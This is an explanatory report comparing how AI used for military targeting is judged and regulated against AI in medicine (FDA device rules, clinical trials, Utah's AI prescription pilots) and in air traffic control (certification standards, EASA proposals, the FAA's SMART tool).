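# Why AI that selects people to kill is judged by a different standard from AI in medicine and air traffic control

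## What exactly is being compared?

AI targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to find, identify, rank or attack military targets, whether or not a person approves each attack. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the United States has used it in war since December 2017, when the Pentagon sent Project Maven software, which analyses drone video and other sensor data, to Iraq, Syria and Somalia. AI also reads medical scans, renews prescriptions and helps to plan air traffic, and a mistake in any of these fields can kill. Many people who accept AI in medicine and air traffic control object to AI targeting. Some philosophers think this objection is a prejudice. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) argues that almost every argument against autonomous weapons applies equally to driverless cars.

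AI is restricted in civilian life as well as in war. A company selling scan-reading software in the United States or the European Union generally needs official clearance or certification for a stated use, and an air traffic service has to satisfy a safety authority before it changes the tools its controllers rely on. Armed forces mostly check their own weapons. The comparison is therefore between different kinds of control, and it is an open question which is strictest in practice.

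### From an output to a death

Suppose a program marks a spot on a mammogram as a likely cancer. A radiologist looks at the image and decides whether to call the woman back. If she comes, she has more imaging and then usually a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine. Doctors propose surgery or chemotherapy only after that, and she can decline. A wrong mark would kill her only if each of these people went along with the error and the treatment then went badly. Fewer people have to make a mistake for a missed tumour to kill her. If the program passes over a real tumour and the radiologist, reassured, misses it too, nobody orders a biopsy and the cancer keeps growing.

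In an air traffic control centre, a program might propose a new route to take an airliner around a storm. The controller checks the route against the other traffic, since her main task is to keep aircraft at least a minimum distance apart. If she accepts it, she radios it to the pilots, who can refuse it. If the new route leads towards another aircraft, the centre's conflict alarm and the collision-avoidance equipment on board give people another chance to notice. As with the scan, there are several safeguards, but they have to work within minutes rather than weeks.

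The best-known case of software marking people as combatants is Lavender, a database that the Israeli military has used to recommend people as targets. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the software reportedly combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. An analyst or officer then has to accept the name, someone has to find the person, a commander has to authorise the strike and a crew has to carry it out. Software can be used at more than one of these steps. Another reported Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", alerts its operators when a chosen target's phone reaches a given place (Blanchard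 and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*).

The sequence can also be very short. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving home about 300 metres away. According to Shabibi, who draws on a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

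At Barisha, the software correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were labourers, as Barakat says, the fatal error was judging the vehicle to be a threat, and on this account a person made that judgement. But without the detection, there might have been nothing to judge. Much of the argument about AI targeting concerns mixed cases like this, where it is hard to say how much the machine contributed to a death.

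A false positive occurs when a system reports a condition that is not present, such as a healthy breast marked as cancerous, a conflict alarm for two aircraft that would have passed safely, or a civilian marked as a combatant. A false negative occurs when the system misses a condition that is present, such as a tumour, a real conflict between flight paths, or an attacker approaching a checkpoint. Either error can kill in any of the three fields. In cancer screening, several people usually examine a false positive before it can do serious physical harm, while a false negative may not be checked again. In targeting, the false positive tends to be the error that leads quickly to a death.

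Published performance figures often cover only one of the two kinds of error, false negatives or false positives. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* reports that Avengers, an AI platform that searches more than 100,000 video streams a month, identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time. That suggests it misses roughly three items in ten. A civilian would want to know how often the platform mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, but the figure doesn't show that.

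### Support systems and autonomous weapons

Soldiers call the sequence from detection to strike the kill chain. The Ukrainian ministry divides it into six steps:

1. Find: detect a possible target.
2. Fix: establish its exact position and confirm what it is.
3. Track: follow its movement.
4. Target: choose the means of attack.
5. Engage: use the weapon.
6. Assess: judge the result and whether to strike again.

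These steps begin when somebody is already looking for a target. Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, use a wider model with four phases: setting the goals of the campaign, drawing up lists of targets and choosing weapons for them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the attack. The wider model is useful because a decision to kill someone can begin long before the mission, when a name goes on a list.

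A decision-support system gives a recommendation that a person then acts on. It can appear in any of the four phases, though Blanchard and Bruun judge that its use in setting a campaign's goals is still mostly aspirational. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, and it belongs only to the execution phase. It still counts as autonomous under the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) if a person told it beforehand what kind of object to look for. The text is a working draft from the group of government experts who discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, and some writers count the landmine as one.

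Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it. People therefore have to limit in advance where, for how long and against what an autonomous weapon may operate, or keep a means of stopping it, while the safeguard for a support system is a user who is able and willing to disagree with it.

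The same machine can fall into either category, depending on its setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which it detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires by itself.

Under human approval, which military writers call having a human "in the loop", a person must approve each action before the system takes it. Under human supervision, or "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Dombrovszki's example of supervision is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The US Department of Defense counts such supervised systems as autonomous weapons. Dombrovszki uses the term only for weapons with no human in or on the loop, and by that definition wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet developed one. Wood and colleagues use the broader definition,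 and write that autonomous weapons, including missiles that home in on radar stations, have existed for decades.

Approval is in principle a stronger safeguard than supervision, because an attack cannot go ahead if the person does nothing, whereas a supervisor has to notice an error in time to stop it. In practice, approval can become a formality. Blanchard and Bruun point to speed and to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own deliberation. They argue that if an officer passively approves whatever the system recommends, the support system has effectively become an autonomous weapon.

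The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated under oath that AI helped US forces strike 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That is an average of one target about every three minutes, but people may have had longer to decide on each one, since many teams may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before.

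### What makes a system opaque

A system is opaque when its users, and often its makers, cannot say why it gave a particular output. Early decision-support systems, from the 1970s on, relied heavily on handwritten decision trees, which a reader could follow from the input to the answer. A modern neural network has no such rules. Training automatically adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs match the examples well enough, and each output depends on a great many of those weights at once. An engineer can inspect every weight and still be unable to say which feature of a scan, or of a person's phone records, led to the output.

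Secrecy and divided labour can make a system more opaque. A military may classify how its system works, or a company may treat it as a trade secret. Blanchard and Bruun also describe a "many hands" problem, in which designers, developers and users each make choices that shape the system's behaviour, so no one person can account for the whole. An officer who sees only a name and a high score may face all of these obstacles at once. Opacity is different from error, however, since even a rule that anyone can read may be a bad one. An opaque system may be right nearly every time, but when it does fail, the user may have no way to tell.

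### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law governs how wars are fought, including who may be attacked. It applies to an attack whether or not AI was involved. Three of its rules come up constantly in this debate, and their main treaty text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim attacks only at the military side. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning and has since gone back to purely civilian use is no longer a lawful target, to adapt an example from the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

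Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. For example, a commander may not destroy an apartment block full of residents to kill one lookout on its roof.

The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If a depot stands next to a market and will be just as valuable a target after the market closes, they should wait until then.

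Philosophers sometimes use "proportionality" to mean something different from the legal rule. Dombrovszki describes it as a duty to use no more force than the objective requires, and he concludes that judging it is a computational task at which machines will do better than people. That conclusion is much less plausible for the legal rule, under which someone must weigh expected civilian deaths against a military gain. A computer may well estimate both better than an officer can, but deciding how many deaths would be excessive is a value judgement that sensor data cannot settle.

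All three rules also depend on facts that change. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make the legal assessment before activating it, and the bus may be serving a different purpose by the time the weapon finds it. A person using a support system can still reassess at the last moment, but may be relying on the system for the facts needed to do so.

### Three questions and four answers

People who argue about a "different standard" for AI targeting are often arguing about different questions. One is whether machines should be forbidden to do lethal targeting at all. Another is whether lethal targeting, where it is allowed, should have to meet a stricter standard than other uses of AI that can kill. A third is whether current law sets a stricter standard, which has to be answered by reading treaties and looking at what states do. The first two questions are about what the rules should be,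 so it is consistent to want a very strict standard while believing that the present one is lax.

As of the end of 2026, the law is unsettled. According to a United Nations transcript, the UN expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, with a set of elements for a possible agreement. Türkiye joined the consensus but said, according to another United Nations transcript, that it understood the references to human judgement and control to create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. In November a larger conference of states gave itself until 2028 to work out a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The scope of existing duties is also partly unclear. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to carry out a weapons review, its own legal check of a new weapon before use. This duty plainly covers autonomous weapons, but according to Blanchard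 and Bruun it is less clear how far it covers decision-support software.

As to what the standard ought to be, four answers are in circulation.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, calls it "morally repugnant" for machines to take a life without human control and wants international law to ban it categorically (Al-Monitor, 2026). The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but part of its case is about risk. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

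Others would apply the same risk test in every field and expect it to give a stricter result for targeting, because more is at stake when the system is wrong. For example, the Ukrainian defence ministry's stated policy is that a person makes the final decision to strike and that the degree of autonomy depends on how much harm an error could do.

Dombrovszki's comparison of autonomous weapons with driverless cars leads to the same outcome test for every field. Under this test, a machine is acceptable if using it results in less wrongful harm than the alternative. He grants that nobody yet knows whether autonomous weapons would pass.

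The remaining answer is that war calls for a looser standard, since a state that holds back may lose to an enemy that does not. Governments rarely put it so bluntly, but it is closest to the negotiating position of Russia and the United States. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that both want more freedom to develop these weapons.

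## What must a medical AI show before it may act on a patient?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the main regulator of AI for diagnosing or treating patients, and it regulates much of this software as a medical device. What a company must show before selling a device depends heavily on how much harm the device could do. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three classes, with Class I for low risk, Class II for moderate risk and Class III for high risk. Makers of all three must register, follow manufacturing-quality rules and report adverse events.

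A Class III device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices are in Class II and usually need a notification called a 510(k). The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, judged by its intended use, technology and performance in tests. A company with a new scan-reading AI can often do this with stored images, without following any patients. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predecessor, the company can ask for a "de novo" classification.

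The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, mostly through the 510(k) route. Clearance therefore often means that a system performs about as well as an older product, though a patient might reasonably assume it means more.

### When a doctor can check the reasoning

Some medical software needs no FDA clearance at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support systems from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

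1. It does not acquire or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

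Software that reads scans does not qualify for the exclusion, however simple it is, because the exclusion does not cover software that analyzes images. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify either, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

The requirement of independent review is the most relevant to targeting. The FDA recommends that the maker meet it by explaining in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, which data it used and how well the software did in clinical studies. For each patient, the doctor should also see which information the software used and whether any was missing. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it still counts as a device because the doctor cannot tell which items in the patient's record it considered,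 whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables mattered most to the result.

The FDA does not ban opaque systems. If a doctor cannot check a program's reasoning, the program fails this criterion and becomes a regulated device, and its maker generally has to satisfy the FDA that it works. Whether good performance is an adequate substitute for an explanation is a separate dispute.

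Software for urgent decisions generally fails the independent-review criterion, even if its reasoning is clear, because the FDA thinks a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency also expects time pressure to worsen automation bias, which can lead professionals to follow bad advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings for this.

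A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can go unregulated, but the same program counts as a regulated medical device if it predicts a cardiac event in the next 24 hours. Alarms for sepsis or stroke are also devices, as is software that uses a radiologist's findings to recommend whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre.

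In most of these cases a doctor still makes the final decision, but the FDA holds that her approval is not a sufficient safeguard if she has no time to think. The same reasoning would apply to an officer who has a minute or two to accept or reject a target recommended by an AI system. Someone other than the officer would need to establish beforehand how often the system is wrong, though it doesn't follow that the system should be forbidden.

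The FDA loosened its approach in 2026. In principle, software that gives a single recommendation is directing the doctor rather than supporting her. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. A program may therefore recommend one antibiotic, based on symptoms and recent hospital stays, even if the FDA has not examined its accuracy. The exception does not cover urgent decisions or the analysis of scans. The Congressional Research Service calls the FDA's recent approach "somewhat deregulatory" and reports that the agency has also considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from premarket notification.

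### The first autonomous diagnosis

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnostic assessment without a specialist interpreting the images. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months.

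Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues describe the deciding trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where clinic staff operated the system after a short standard training. Certified photographers also examined each participant more thoroughly, taking wide-field stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's layers. Expert graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin then judged whether each person had more than mild disease, and the researchers compared the software's results with the graders' judgments.

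The two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The targets, set before the trial, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

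The system produced a usable result for 96.1% of participants. Of the 198 people found to have more than mild disease, it missed about 25. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, so the true sensitivity could be slightly under it.

Letting the system work alone can be justified even though it misses one case in eight. Many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, and someone wrongly cleared is supposed to come back within a year, when the disease will often still be treatable. The FDA authorised the system only for adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. It had a stated purpose, defined operating conditions and a pass mark that its makers could not adjust after seeing the results.

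The trial had weaknesses. Abràmoff founded the company that made the system, and the trial measured agreement with expert graders, not whether fewer people went blind.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden came closer to measuring what happens to patients. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. The researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this double reading or to a process in which AI first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the examinations with the highest score and one read the rest, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

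In results published in 2025, screening found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the other group, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Some small cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily better. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They include tumours that the screening missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later.

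Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers and the standard group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count the new process as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and the result met that standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

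This is strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without making screening worse. It would take a longer study to establish whether using AI prevents deaths. A radiologist also read every image in the trial, so the results don't show how the software would perform by itself. Even so, few AI products of any kind have been tested in a randomised comparison of this size, and US law did not require one before such software could be sold.

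### After release

Device regulation was designed for products that change little after approval. A maker that significantly changes its device generally has to make a new submission. This works better for a hip implant than for a model that engineers want to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in advance what it intends to modify and how it will assess each modification, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission, provided that the device remains safe and effective.

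Suppose a company wants its scan-reading software to handle images from a new type of scanner. In its plan, the company might commit to retraining the model on such images and releasing the update only if sensitivity and specificity stay above stated levels on a separate test set. As with the eye trial, the company accepts a pass mark before it knows the result. Extending the software to a different disease would normally need a new submission.

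Makers also have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. They may recall a faulty device, which for software often means sending out a correction while the product stays in use. Both steps depend on somebody noticing the fault, and by the time doctors find a tumour that scan-reading software missed, nobody may connect it with the software. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor them.

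In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Lee and colleagues examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of the devices were involved in 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. That association doesn't prove that a trial would have caught the faults, but the early timing suggests that some of them could have been found before release.

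In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices. People who hold up medicine as the model for military AI should consider this gap as well as the two trials.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing how far a state can go in letting AI act on patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to try a new use of AI. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions, and the service went live in January 2026.

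The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The system may renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Most of the listed drugs are fairly routine, but they include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, and carelessly renewing any of these could kill a patient.

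A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. She can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can query the renewal.

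Human control loosens over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards, and from then on doctors check a monthly sample of 5–10%. Only the first phase counts as human approval, and the later checks are weaker even than human supervision because the patient may already have the pills when a doctor looks at the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will review only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be less than the agreement requires.

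The company must report how often doctors agree with the system, but the agreement's benchmarks don't include a minimum percentage for moving to the next phase. In this respect, the Utah pilot is less demanding than the eye disease trial.

Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The system referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious.

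At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would want more information about roughly 65 of them, and about 20 would have neither doctor's support. Some disagreement is normal, and according to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewers might not have known about it. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

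About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without such an assessment could stay on poor treatment for months or years.

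State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. That answers the worry about immediate danger, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when the doctor's check will come too late or not at all. The American College of Physicians has raised the same concern about renewals that no doctor reviews at the time. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so the headline description of AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor was not yet accurate.

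Other critics have looked beyond the decision itself. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a patient's regular doctor receives no alert when Doctronic renews a prescription, although the renewal appears in the Surescripts database. In commentary described by TechTarget, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company expands an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received.

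Utah's programme has expanded. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that it had permission to let AI issue first-time prescriptions, beginning with creams and other topical treatments for acne in adults. The system does not cover severe acne or oral drugs, and it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system will issue prescriptions by itself and a doctor will review them daily. After that, doctors will check a weekly sample. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Utah has also authorised a second prescription-renewal service, from August AI, which had not started by early October.

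Acne cream is a cautious place to begin, but the legal position is less clear, because Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether the FDA authorised it. The January guidance suggests that it is a device, since the system analyses pictures of the patient's face and serves patients directly. Doctronic's system also serves patients directly, and it uses generative AI, which the FDA appeared not to have authorised in any device by June. Yet the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme. For now, the conditions that the state negotiated with each company provide most of the patients' protection.

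## What must an AI show before it may direct aircraft?

Aviation regulators decide how strictly to treat a system by how much harm its failure could do. The FDA does something similar with its three classes of device, but aviation regulators also set numerical limits on how often a failure may happen, with lower limits for more harmful failures.

The US rule for airliners, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any design in which a single failure could cause one. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, according to the training company Sassofia (2023). Regulators' guidance translates "extremely improbable" into a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour, as Sassofia (2024) explains. Less severe failures may be more frequent:

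| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much less margin for error, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
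| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner might have about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and shared the allowance equally among them:

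10⁻⁷ per flight hour ÷ 100 possible failures = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each

If airlines had 5,000 aircraft of one model and flew each for 3,000 hours a year, they could expect a given catastrophic failure about once every 67 years.

Demonstrating such a rate by test flying would take more than a billion hours, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is invalid if one cause, such as ice, can disable both. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns that a single technique for making a design safe is seldom adequate.

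### Software in the air and on the ground

Software does not wear out. A programming error is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur, so engineers have no accepted way to calculate a failure rate for software. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, makers must develop and check software more rigorously when its failure would be more severe. They must meet 71 objectives at level A, the most severe, 26 at level D and none at level E.

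At level A, developers must trace the code back to written requirements, and testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program raises the wing panels that help slow an aircraft, but only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are at idle. Testers must show that changing either condition alone changes whether the panels rise.

A neural network fits this method badly because the values of its weights can't be traced to written requirements. Testers can run every line of the network's code with a handful of inputs and still learn very little about how it will handle other inputs.

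Ground-based air traffic control software has a companion standard, DO-278A, with six levels. The larger difference is that authorities certify an aircraft as a design, whereas an air traffic service has to assess each change to its system of people, procedures and equipment. In the European Union, the service notifies its safety authority, which decides whether the risk warrants reviewing the change before it takes effect. A 2023 regulation added certification for the ground equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart.

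In the United States, the FAA runs air traffic control, and a separate office within the agency oversees its safety. This is closer to how armed forces check their own weapons than to how the FDA regulates medical device companies.

Ground software is often assigned a less demanding level than flight controls because people have more options when it fails. If controllers lose their radar picture, they can space aircraft further apart or stop departures, and the pilots still have their own instruments. If an airliner's flight controls fail in the air, the crew can't stop to have them repaired.

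### Europe's proposals for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to fill the gap that neural networks leave in the older standards. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** the AI assists a person who is taking in information or making a decision.
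- **Level 2:** the AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** the AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

Level 1 covers decision-support systems, and Level 2 resembles human supervision. The levels describe how work is divided between people and the AI, so a high level does not by itself mean a high risk. The amount of evidence a maker must produce depends on the danger and on how much people rely on the system. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should need it if people rely on unchecked output in work that affects safety. The FDA makes nearly the same distinction based on whether a doctor can review the software's reasoning.

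For systems that do need approval, EASA wants evidence about the training as well as the finished product. A maker should explain how it selected and labelled its data, whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and how well the model performs on unfamiliar or disturbed inputs. It should also plan to detect whether performance declines after release. EASA holds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether that person could realistically do what is expected of them when things go wrong.

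The paper's governing principle is that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The rule is demanding because it makes no allowance for new technology. A maker who cannot explain a network in the traditional way has to find other evidence that it is as safe as the regulator would otherwise require.

Most of this is not yet law. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA says the proposal should maintain the current level of safety and lay the basis for using AI in more parts of aviation. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, the guidance in which it works out ideas before making rules. The second issue, from March 2024, already covered Levels 1 and 2. Europe has a fairly detailed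 account of what an AI should have to show, but little experience of applying it to a system with real authority over aircraft.

### SMART

The United States has gone ahead with a large advisory system. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning tool that uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace restrictions. The tool predicts where traffic will build up and suggests better routes and departure times, preferably before the aircraft leave the gate.

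The FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a twelve-year, $875 million contract in June 2026. On 21 September, the agency began using the SMART system for flights at the three main airports around Washington, D.C., and on 10 November it announced that it was extending the system to all 22 centres that control high-altitude and long-distance traffic. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that specialists in Washington study the system's output and send proposals to a national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes the proposals to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them.

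Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated, typically by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising height. The president of their union, Nick Daniels, took the same position in April, saying "Humans will separate airplanes," according to FLYING's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026). He described SMART as a tool for planning each day in advance and thought it could give controllers more time for emergencies.

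The union's position on the tool itself is less settled. Daniels called the union a "partner" in April, but by the launch it was telling reporters that it had played no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, according to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a retired controller, told NPR that he was not worried about the AI going rogue, since people would still keep the aircraft apart, but he doubted whether it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

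More than two dozen members of Congress said in a letter of 9 October that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had also heard that some front-line staff learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all. A few days later, House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to examine the software. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) quotes their worry that it might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Representative Don Beyer, also a sceptic, said that a conversation with the FAA's head had eased some of his concerns, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026).

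The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights around Washington, fewer than four a day, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. These savings measure efficiency and do not show whether the new routes ever overloaded a controller somewhere else. The lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, but the FAA expanded SMART nationally on the fiftieth day, and in its announcement it did not answer their questions about testing and training. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that House Democrats were again asking for details on 24 November.

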